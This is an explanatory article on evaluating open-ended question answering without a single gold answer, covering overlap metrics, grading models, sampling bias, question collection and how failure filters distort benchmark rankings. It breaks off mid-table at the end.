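# Evaluating Open-Ended Question Answering Without a Single Gold Answer

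## Why some questions have no single correct answer to grade against

Question answering is the task of replying correctly and usefully to a question in ordinary language. The system may be a language model alone, or a model with a search engine and other tools. Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for marking the replies. The result is usually one average score.

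For a long time, most benchmarks asked for a name, a date or a number, and a short program compared the system's reply with a stored reference answer (called a "gold answer" when it is treated as the only correct one). This works badly for open-ended questions, which can have several different answers that deserve full marks. For example, two good physics teachers explaining why ice floats will use different words and probably different facts, so a program that has only one teacher's answer cannot reliably grade the other's.

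### Four reasons for having several good answers

The mildest reason is that a fixed fact can be worded in many ways, and the marker only has to recognise it. In Natural Questions-Open, a popular benchmark of factual questions, the reference answer to "when was the canadian pacific railway started and finished?" is "between 1881 and 1885", which the reply "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" fails to match. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked such mismatches by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* and counted this reply as correct.

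Other questions have several correct answers. The benchmark's reference answers to "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" omit the United States Postal Service, which is also correct, and nobody could be sure of listing every correct answer. For some questions, though, the full set is small enough to write out. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 such questions, each with three to ten items in its answer. Its scoring method pairs each item in a reply with the closest match in the reference list, and a grading model (a language model that marks answers) then judges each pair separately. Missing and invented items both lower the score.

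Long answers to the same question may cover different material. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, by Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), an expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides. One named a hormone and exposure to the sun. The other described a theory that skull growth tightens a band of tissue over the scalp. The two answers overlap only a little. The expert preferred the one that gave more causes, but noted that both left out genetics. Across the study, experts often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that the experts were not at fault, because one reader values completeness and another values ease of reading.

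Finally, informed people disagree about the substance of some questions, such as "Should voting be compulsory?" Two political scientists with the same turnout figures can reach opposite answers because they weigh participation and personal freedom differently. A reference answer that takes a side would mark the other side wrong, so these questions need their own grading methods. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran excluded subjective questions from their benchmark. Their example is a request for the top ten vegan restaurants in New York, where any stored list would test whether a model had read one particular website. Excluding such questions avoids this grading problem, but the benchmark then doesn't measure how systems handle them.

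The ambiguous question "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" has many right answers only because it lacks a date, and adding a date leaves just one.

### Exact match, token F1 and how they fail

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, defined the two measures that dominated the marking of short answers in the form that later work copied. One of them, exact match, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then gives a reply 1 if it is identical to any reference answer and 0 otherwise. Common versions also ignore capitalization.

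Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the reply and the reference as bags of words, with no order, and counts the words that they share. Precision is the shared words as a fraction of the reply, recall is the shared words as a fraction of the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in reply} + \text{words in reference}}$$

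Where a question has several reference answers, the reply gets its best F1 against any of them.

Even people do not score full marks under these rules. When Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one person's answers against other people's, the answers scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most mismatches were harmless, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 by exact match and 0.67 by F1.

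The results are much worse for explanations. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the reference answer is "ice is less dense than water". The table scores four replies and adds ROUGE-L, an overlap measure from summarization research that works like F1 but counts only the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
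|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen water expands, so it floats | yes | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ice is less dense than water, because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules further apart | yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ice is more dense than water | no | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| water is less dense than ice | no | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first reply shares one word of six with the reference, and the third shares five of six. Exact match gives all four replies the same score. Both overlap measures rank the two false replies above the two correct ones. They count every word equally, although the meaning depends on "less" and "more". They also lower the second reply's score for its extra words, even though those words make it a better explanation. The last reply has the same words as the reference in a different order, so its F1 is perfect.

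Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much this matters on 301 factual benchmark questions, using answers from 12 systems. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third settled disagreements. DPR, a system that searches Wikipedia and copies out a phrase, scored 45.9% by exact match and 58.8% by human judgment. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model working from memory, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment, because it wrote sentences while the benchmark's reference answers were phrases. Putting 64 example questions and answers in its prompt raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged score by only 4, because the examples mostly showed it what form the answers should take.

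People accepted 493 answers that exact match had marked wrong. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference. Another 20.6% answered list-style questions, and 15.0% were either more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" versus "July 4, 1960".

The same problem occurs with newer models. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic marks with human ones on 1,288 answers from eight models. These were short factual answers, the easiest kind to mark by matching, yet exact match correlated with human judgment at only 0.22 on average and F1 at 0.40, while the best grading model reached 0.85. One strong model, Llama 3.1 70B, never matched a reference exactly, often because of small differences such as writing "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5".

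### The history of scoring long answers by overlap

Research on long answers nevertheless began with word overlap. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected 272,000 questions, such as how jellyfish function without brains, from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers used the reply with the most votes as the single reference for each question and scored systems by their word overlap with it, using ROUGE. They knew this was a weakness, since 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that met their vote threshold for validity. They kept ROUGE because they found it useful for ranking related models over the whole benchmark.

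Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed how misleading such a ranking could be. They built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then tested answers that could not be good. Repeating the question five times scored a ROUGE-L of 20.0 on the validation questions, while two published systems that search Wikipedia before writing scored 16.1 and 18.5. A randomly chosen answer to a different question scored 16.2.

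ROUGE-L was no more reliable at the top of the scale. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, got 21.2. But volunteers who compared the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the machine's 14%. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of acceptable long answers. Two excellent answers to a question like "What causes traffic?" may share few words beyond "traffic".

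Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics, including several that use neural networks to compare meanings, and none matched human preferences reliably. On the pairs of answers that their experts judged, ROUGE picked the preferred answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Always choosing the longer answer picked it 68% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

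Measures based on meaning can also fail by giving everything a high score. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, compared four small language models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of what Reddit users had written. Fewer than 8% of the models' words overlapped with the summaries, but one measure of similarity in meaning gave all four models over 99%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models kept the meaning and changed the words. That seems generous, because the measure barely separates the models, whose scores lie within half a point of each other. A language model also wrote the summaries. A separate test for contradiction is more informative. Fewer than 7% of the answers contradicted the summary, but between 86% and 90% neither followed from it nor conflicted with it. Sensible answers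 that make different points would produce this pattern, but so would irrelevant answers, and comparison with one reference cannot distinguish the two.

Evaluators went from overlap scoring to graders that read the answer. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, describe the move to grading models that need no reference text and either score an answer or choose the better of two. Other evaluators replace the reference answer with a list of key points that a good answer should contain, or with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 open-ended research tasks. Two answers with almost no sentences in common can both meet such criteria.

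Grading models also make mistakes. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the grader, it accepted 30 of its own long answers that people had rejected for unsupported claims. GPT-4 accepted 9 when used as the grader.

### What the score estimates

An evaluation has the same five parts whatever the grader. Someone chooses the questions, and someone decides whether the system may search the live web, a stored collection of documents or nothing at all. The system answers, the grader marks each answer, and the evaluator averages the marks.

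Most people want to know how well the system would do on a whole target population of questions, such as every medical question that patients type into a search engine or every question that a firm's customers send in. The score on the listed questions estimates the system's average quality over that population. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) recommends defining the quantity first, then choosing a method for estimating it, and correcting for any mismatch between the population and the sample.

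*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates two quantities that a single percentage tends to blur. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because it also depends on which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

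Write $\mu$ for the true average quality over the target population, $\bar{s}$ for the score, and $\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}]$ for the average score over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, each with a fresh draw of questions and fresh answers. The error in the score then splits into two pieces:

$$\bar{s} - \mu = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\bar{s}] - \mu)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(\bar{s} - \mathbb{E}[\bar{s}])}_{\text{random error}}$$

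Random error changes each time an evaluation is repeated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, attributes it to the random selection of questions and to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Using more questions reduces error from both sources, but it doesn't remove bias, which stays the same in every repetition.

If a system deserves credit on 70% of the questions in the target population, and the grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers but makes no other mistakes, the expected score is 63%, a bias of minus 7 points. With 100 randomly drawn questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37 / 100}$, or about 4.8 points. Increasing the sample to 10,000 questions reduces the standard error to about half a point but leaves the bias unchanged.

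Bias can come from the documents and the questions as well as the grader. A stored collection of documents may lack a page that a system needed. The questions may also differ from the target population. Krishnappa and colleagues, for example, filtered out replies that looked like refusals, which cut 15,000 questions to 11,515. The lost questions were mostly about personal experiences, emotions and physical sensations, so the averages describe a narrower range of questions than Reddit users supplied. Miller's formulas would not show this bias, because they measure only random error and rest on the assumption that the questions are a random draw.

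A biased scoring method can still rank systems correctly if it lowers every score by the same amount. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested a crude rule that marks an answer correct if it contains a reference answer. On individual answers, the rule agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other (64 versus 96 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100). Yet it ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

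Exact match can misrank systems when it underrates some more than others. In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, it scored DPR, which copies short phrases, 13 points lower than human judges did, and InstructGPT, which writes sentences, 59 points lower. As a result, exact match put DPR 33 points ahead of InstructGPT, while the human judges put it 13 points behind.

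## Collecting and checking the questions

To keep bias out of the score, evaluators need questions that match the target population. A sound procedure for collecting them has eight steps:

1. State the target population.
2. Choose a source of questions.
3. Draw candidates from it by a written rule, at random where possible.
4. Rewrite the candidates that need it, and keep the original wording on file.
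5. Test each question for ambiguity, and check that the available sources can answer it.
6. Fix a date if the answer can change.
7. Have a second expert review the question.
8. Record every question dropped, and why.

### Stating the target population

A useful description of the questions to collect specifies who asked them, when, and through which product. For example, "questions that adults typed into this hospital's website in the first half of 2026" identifies the records to sample, while "medical questions" is too vague.

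A benchmark does not have to mirror usage. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a study of the prompts people use to track how brands appear in AI answers, distinguishes three aims. A controlled benchmark compares systems on fixed cases. A strategic panel gives extra weight to situations someone considers important. A usage estimate tries to match how often a defined group asks each kind of question. Benchmarks and panels mislead when presented as usage estimates.

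The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a test set for "deep research" systems, which search many web pages and write a long report with citations. Experts wrote 20 questions for law and 20 for finance, and the developers picked 10 real business queries for each of seven other fields. Law and finance therefore make up 40 of the 110 questions, which may not match how often users ask about them.

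Readers may struggle to tell which aim a benchmark has. Three audits in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that documentation explains where the data came from more clearly than whom the evaluation is for.

### Five sources of questions

| Source | What it supplies | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real users | Actual topics, wording and frequencies | Private details, people who don't use the product, and questions that users have given up asking |
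| Commissioned experts | Precise, demanding questions that the writer knows how to grade | Beginners' questions, vague wording, and any measure of frequency |
| Client work | Requests with a real purpose and real constraints | Confidential material, and questions that nobody pays to have answered |
| Published papers and reviews | Questions with a documented answer, and new ones whenever papers appear | Everyday questions, and questions on which nobody has published |
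| Language models | Many questions at low cost, spread across a chosen set of documents | Terse or muddled wording, and questions that the documents can't answer |

User logs give the closest estimate of what people ask, but the estimate can be less accurate if the sample is unrepresentative or the questions are edited for privacy. *MiroEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks, 65 of them inspired by what users asked during a closed internal test. Its developers rewrote these questions to protect privacy, sorted them by difficulty, and generated the other 35 automatically from web trends. People in a closed test may not resemble the public, and the rewritten questions no longer match exactly what the testers typed.

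Questions that come from papers can favor a single known answer. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "problem inversion", which starts from a known result and works back to a question, such as which material has a given set of measured properties. Because the answers are fixed, they are easy to check, but the method is a poor fit for open-ended questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that ReportBench, which builds its prompts from published survey articles, favors systems that reproduce the survey over systems that give different but valid answers.

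Model-generated questions differ from the ones people ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared questions that a model wrote from a set of documents with questions that people submitted in a survey before a system's launch. People mostly wanted to check class schedules, confirm exam deadlines or submit forms. Their questions were short, often a single phrase, and repeatedly led to the same few pages. The model's questions were longer, ranged over the whole collection, and were by design all answerable from the documents. Nearly half of the human questions needed live data or a refusal, and standard generated test sets contain neither kind.

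Queries from language models imitating users can make a weak system look usable. *AutoSim* (2026) ran the same keyword search with these queries and with queries from real users. On the harder of two sets of conversations, a standard imitator's queries scored 0.15 on a search-quality scale from 0 to 1, while real users' queries scored 0.02. The real queries were shorter, but that did not explain the gap. An imitator that the researchers adapted by changing its weights scored 0.03. No imitator showed a detectable bias on the easier set, so the distortion appeared only where real users were struggling.

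Generating questions also takes less human time than checking them. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) describes an automatic process that turns a simple question into a research task, using an average of about 14 rounds and 265 tool calls. Three senior researchers then spent 182 hours reviewing a random sample of 100 tasks.

### How three recent benchmarks chose their questions

Three benchmarks from 2025 relied on people to write their questions. Sharma and colleagues' *ResearchRubrics* covers everyday and academic research. Wang, Jung and colleagues recruited working professionals for *ProfBench*. Wang, Ming and colleagues began *LiveResearchBench* by surveying users.

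| | ResearchRubrics | ProfBench | LiveResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 101 | 80 | 100 |
| Fields | Nine, including AI, history, business and consumer research, plus a miscellaneous group | Physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with 20 questions each | Seven, including health, law, business and education |
| Labor | Over 2,800 hours | 10 to 20 hours per question | Over 1,500 hours |
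| Writers | People with strong science or technical backgrounds, working in fields they knew | 38 people from 8 countries with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience | Experts from companies and universities |
| Source of ideas | User forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming | Tasks that the writers might give a junior colleague | A survey and interviews |
| Use of language models | None | Forbidden | Suggested clarifications and drafted the grading checklists |
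| Comparison with what users ask | None reported | None reported | The survey set the mix of tasks and fields |

ResearchRubrics took roughly 28 hours of labor per question, and LiveResearchBench roughly 15. These figures include work on the grading criteria, and ProfBench's hours also include grading sample answers, so they overstate the time spent on the questions alone.

The writers' backgrounds affect which questions get written. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong technical background who is good at designing tasks, rather than a specialist in each prompt's subject. AI and machine learning is their largest category, with 17 of the 101 prompts. Some of the ideas for prompts came from places where people post real questions, but Sharma and colleagues do not report checking whether the finished set resembles what people ask research systems.

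ProfBench limited each writer to five tasks and required a short rationale for every prompt. It barred documents that are not on the public internet, so the questions resemble professional work but lack the confidential files that much of it depends on. Writers had to aim for tasks that would be difficult for the strongest models of July 2025, which pushes the set toward hard questions. Keeping only questions that chosen models got wrong has a similar effect. Wang, Jung and colleagues criticize another benchmark for asking about the investment philosophies of Warren Buffett and two other investors, since an educated generalist could answer after a few searches. The criticism is fair if the aim is to test professional skill, but plenty of ordinary users might ask that question.

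LiveResearchBench came closest to consulting users. Its survey asked people what they would ask a deep research agent. Of the respondents, 49% were general users, 27% were company professionals and 24% were researchers. Understanding a topic, searching widely for information and ranking things together made up 64% of the responses, while comparisons of pros and cons made up 2%. This is evidence about the mix of tasks, although what people say they would ask may differ from what they type. The benchmark gives little evidence of how users word their questions, because experts wrote the final versions.

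### Turning a vague question into a usable one

Under LiveResearchBench's written guidelines, reviewers check whether web search and analysis can answer a question, whether the request is clear, and whether anything is missing. Where relevant, they also check the intended audience and format. *DRBench Pro* (2026) adds a check on whether the question deserves a research report. To find ambiguities, Wang, Ming and colleagues had two deep research systems propose clarifying questions, because one might miss something. Human experts then decided how to revise each question.

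One ResearchRubrics prompt began as "is socail media good or bad for us?", followed by a request for a quick verdict with examples. It passes the research check because there is plenty of evidence and the findings are mixed. It fails on clarity because "us" could mean teenagers, voters or everyone, and "good" could refer to mood, friendships, politics or income. It also has no date, and it is hard to answer by research alone, since no study can settle how much one person's new friendships should count against another's lost sleep.

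An evaluator interested in advice for parents could rewrite it like this:

> What does research published by June 30, 2026 show about how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how strong is the evidence? The answer is for parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in Europe.

This version still allows several good answers, such as that the average effect is small, that heavy users suffer most, or that the studies cannot separate cause from effect.

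In the ResearchRubrics benchmark, the final prompt requires an analysis across key areas of society, with benefits and harms in each, and answers earn points for covering at least five areas. LiveResearchBench's question on the same subject concentrates on European teenagers, defines "good for society" along four dimensions and requires six arguments on each side. The table shows what happens to five reasonable answers to the original question.

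| Answer to the original question | Parents' version | ResearchRubrics version | LiveResearchBench version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for adults, who use it to find work and customers | Ruled out | One area among several | Ruled out |
| Bad for democracy, because false claims spread | Ruled out | One area among several | Only as it affects teenagers |
| Bad for teenagers' mental health, explained in depth | Allowed | One area among several | One dimension of four |
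| Many harms and one real benefit | Allowed | Needs benefits in every area | Ruled out |
| A two-sentence verdict | Too short | Too short | Too short |

Requiring six arguments on each side is the most restrictive choice. If the evidence supported nine harms and two benefits, an accurate system would have to drop three harms and add four benefits that the evidence didn't support.

Rewriting also moves the questions away from how people write. LiveResearchBench's guidelines reject "How has LLM technology evolved and what are the current trends?" as too broad, though someone new to language models could easily ask it, and understanding a topic was the most common request in the benchmark's own survey. ResearchRubrics deliberately keeps 17 prompts that leave three or more important factors open, but those are its longest, averaging 130 words. *DRBench* (2025) compares benchmarks whose sample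 questions range from "Is the COVID vaccine dangerous" to prompts several sentences long.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) found that adding context to underspecified questions can change how often one model beats another and even flip rankings. So if the target population includes vague questions, the evaluator should test both the original and rewritten wording and report both scores.

### Fixing the date

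The answers to many questions change over time. LiveResearchBench puts a placeholder in such questions and replaces it with the date of the evaluation. This keeps the questions current and makes memorized answers less useful. But two systems tested six months apart get different questions, and any stored grading criteria may be out of date for the later test.

A fixed date, such as "as of June 30, 2026", is the better choice for comparing systems over time. It gives every system the same question and suits a stored collection of documents. But the question becomes dated, and later models may have learned the answer in training. With a moving date, evaluators should test all the systems in the same few days.

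### Second reviewers and a record of what was dropped

The writer of a question knows what it is supposed to mean, and so is unlikely to notice a second meaning. In ResearchRubrics, a second expert worked with the writer until both the prompt and its rubric were acceptable, and a third expert then reviewed them independently. The third expert is more likely to spot an ambiguity, because the second has already discussed the question with its writer. As a simple extra test, the reviewer can write down what the question asks before seeing any grading criteria.

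LiveResearchBench had annotators rate each question, separate quality-control experts agree or disagree with the ratings, and a third group resolve conflicts. The guidelines' example of a well-specified question asks about the US electric vehicle market in 2025, but the note explaining why it is clear mistakenly gives the year as 2024.

Reviews can change a lot. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the grading criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Discarded questions matter more for bias, but neither Sharma and colleagues nor Wang, Ming and colleagues report how many they discarded.

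The record should hold each candidate question's original wording, its source, any rewrite, the decision and the reason. Reasons might include ambiguity, duplication, private information, a need for live data, or sources that the evaluator could not store. Counting the reasons shows how the final set differs from the original draw, for example if the evaluator dropped every question that needed live data.

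### Finding faulty questions from the answers

Some faults become visible only after models have answered. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for them statistically. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then assume that a model's average score fully summarizes its ability. It follows that the chance of model $i$ answering question $j$ correctly is

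$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. Educational testers call this the Rasch model. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so results on any two questions should not correlate negatively across models. If a question's results run against the rest, weaker models are doing better on it than stronger ones, and an expert should look at it.

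The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of those questions were faulty. The faults were ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and grading errors. On one arithmetic question, the grading marked "$7.00" wrong and "$7" right. One safety test checked whether models would write a negative stereotype by asking for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood and wrote about actual birds scored better.

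Faulty questions can also change model rankings. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5% of which were invalid. After the revision, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

They also tried a language model as a first reviewer, giving it the question, the reference answer and several models' responses. On 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. Most were grading errors, which people are slow to find because they have to read the models' answers as well as the question.

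The statistical method can make a sound question look suspicious if the question tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, far more than the three systems Sharma and colleagues tested or the 17 that Wang, Ming and colleagues tested. The method also needs right-or-wrong marks, and extending it to free-form answers is still future work. Evaluators of open-ended questions can still apply the basic idea by listing the questions on which generally weaker systems beat stronger ones, then rereading those questions, their grading criteria and the answers.

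## How question selection changes scores and rankings

After collecting sound questions, many evaluators discard the easy ones. They often use a failure filter, which keeps a question only if one or more chosen models answered it wrongly. Removing easy questions is sensible because a benchmark on which every model scores 95% gives little idea of which is best. But a failure filter lowers some models' scores more than others', so it can give different ranks to systems that answer equally well.

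*APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that leading models scored high on the original pool of 599 accounting tasks, which left little room to separate them. The developers therefore ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the tasks and built the benchmark from the ten groups of tasks on which those models did worst, judging each group by its 16 hardest tasks.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter filter for difficult academic questions with short or multiple-choice answers. Before anyone could submit a question, the organizers' software tested it on four to six leading models. People could submit a short-answer question only if every model failed it, but one model could pass a multiple-choice question because it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed the filter in more than 70,000 attempts, and the public benchmark has 2,500.

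### How a filter penalizes the model that it uses

Suppose models A and B each average 70% on a pool of 1,000 questions. A always answers 500 of them correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the other 500, so its average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An evaluator runs A once on the whole pool and keeps the questions A gets wrong. There are about 500 × 0.6 = 300 of these, all from the 500 that A doesn't always answer correctly.

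A's original answers to those 300 questions are all wrong, so counting them would give A a score of 0%. If the evaluator runs A again, A scores about 40%, because it still has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. That is 30 points below its average on the full pool.

B's score depends on which questions it is weak on. Suppose that B, like A, always gets 500 questions right and has a 40% chance of getting each of the rest right.

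| B's 500 weak questions | A's score on a rerun | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones as A's | 40% | 40% |
| Unrelated to A's | 40% | 70% |
| The ones that A always gets right | 40% | 100% |

Models A and B are equally good on the full pool in every row. The filter separates them because it deletes the questions that only A got right and keeps the ones that only B would have got right. A model with the same weak spots as A, such as another version from the same developer, may lose as many points as A. A model with different weak spots can score much higher than A without being any better.

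Removing the questions that a model gets wrong instead favors that model. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems from which the developers removed those that GPT-5 failed to solve. They intended the problems for training and warn that this filtering would probably favor GPT-5's model family if anyone used the set as a benchmark. In the example above, keeping only the questions that A got right would leave 700. A would score about 83% on a rerun, and B would still score 70% if its weaknesses were unrelated to A's.

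### How a filter concentrates faulty answer keys

A model can also fail a question because the answer key (the stored reference answer) is wrong. The grader then rejects correct answers, and the question looks hard.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 keys are wrong, or 5%, and that the filtering model correctly answers 70% of the other 950 questions. It fails the remaining 285. It also appears to fail all 50 questions with wrong keys, assuming that it never makes the same mistake as the key. The filter therefore keeps 335 questions, of which 50, or 15%, have wrong keys. If $e$ is the share of wrong keys in the pool and $p$ is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, the share after filtering is

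$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

A better filtering model leaves a larger share of questions with wrong keys, because it removes more of the sound ones. If the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, 34% of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers in Humanity's Last Exam, after outside experts checked samples of 200 questions and the question writers had a chance to reply. In a check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

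The filter is probably not the only cause. Hard questions are difficult to write correctly, and the organizers didn't expect reviewers to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. Large prizes for difficult questions may also have encouraged obscure or tricky ones. But a filter this strict can produce such rates even when only a small share of submissions are faulty. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, or 16%.

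Corrections to the benchmark provide better evidence that some questions had seemed hard because they were faulty. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions. The experts certified 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 (sometimes only in the explanation) and left 689 as uncertain. On the text-only questions with a corrected problem or answer, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after them. Each model then did better on these questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole, which means that many of the corrected questions had been fairly easy but had bad answer keys.

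Part of the rise may come from the repair method, because language models proposed some of the repairs before experts chose the final version. A repair that starts from a model's answer is more likely to agree with other models' answers. The corrections barely changed the overall ranking of the seven models, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

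Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions, but selecting for low scores can also favor open-ended questions with faulty rubrics. Suppose a rubric awards four of its ten points for a claim that later research has overturned. An accurate answer can earn at most six points, so the question seems harder than it is, and a filter that selects low-scoring questions will tend to keep it. The same applies to a rubric that recognizes only one side of a contested question.

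Evaluators should therefore recheck questions after filtering. In the example, rechecking all 335 retained questions would uncover all 50 wrong keys, while rechecking 335 questions drawn at random from the original pool would uncover about 17.

### Evidence that the choice of filtering model matters

The most extensive experiment, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), filtered each of four existing test sets once with each of 18 language models of the time. Two of the sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filtering method trains many small classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, then drops a question if enough of the classifiers answer it correctly.

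Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. On one sentence set, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After Phang and colleagues filtered it with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing scores about 33% on this task.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Part of this change was noise, because scores on the sentence sets bunched between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions can move a model several places. On the common-sense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their order varied.

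Nearly all models built on the same base model as the filter fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, which matches the penalty for model A in the worked example. The same pattern appeared in a test that people wrote to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did no better than chance on it, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than chance.

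Filtering also selected questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labeled each item in the sentence sets, and they agreed less about the items left by stronger filtering models. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. For open-ended questions, this suggests that keeping the questions a model fails would raise the share of contested questions, which are the hardest to grade fairly.

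These models were tiny by current standards, and Phang and colleagues used only one filtering model at a time, so the effects may differ in size today. A check on newer models is inconclusive. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. The researchers generated 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models had refused. Like the physics filter, this rule selects questions that the filtering models handled well, so it could raise the scores of their model families.

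Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from other families. The 15 averaged about 7.3 out of 10 for safety, compared with 6.2 for the other three. A test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three models in one group, it could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be tiny or large.

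Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the Claude and GPT models, which averaged about 8.8 and have a reputation for strong safety training. The other three families scored close to or below the outside models. The explanation is plausible, but average scores alone don't show whether a model is safer or the filter favors it. A more direct test would be to also run every model on the 1,415 discarded questions. If the filter favors certain families, their scores should rise more than other models' scores from the full set to the filtered one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some filtering effect may remain.

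*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) reports a better-controlled experiment on a related problem. Its developers used language models to build a secure-programming benchmark, then built 40 more scenarios with a different set of models. They tested both sets of models on both benchmarks, along with models that had built neither. The models ranked similarly on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation above 0.9, and no builder had a systematic advantage on its own benchmark. This suggests that models can help write a test without favoring themselves, but it doesn't show what happens when evaluators discard the questions that those models can answer.

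### How the mix of topics changes the ranking

The share of questions from each subject can change a ranking even without a filter. In Phan and colleagues' text-only results, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1%. In the humanities, DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.4% and o3-mini scored 5.2%. The table combines the two subjects in different proportions.

| Mathematics | Humanities | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Leader |
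|---|---|---|---|---|
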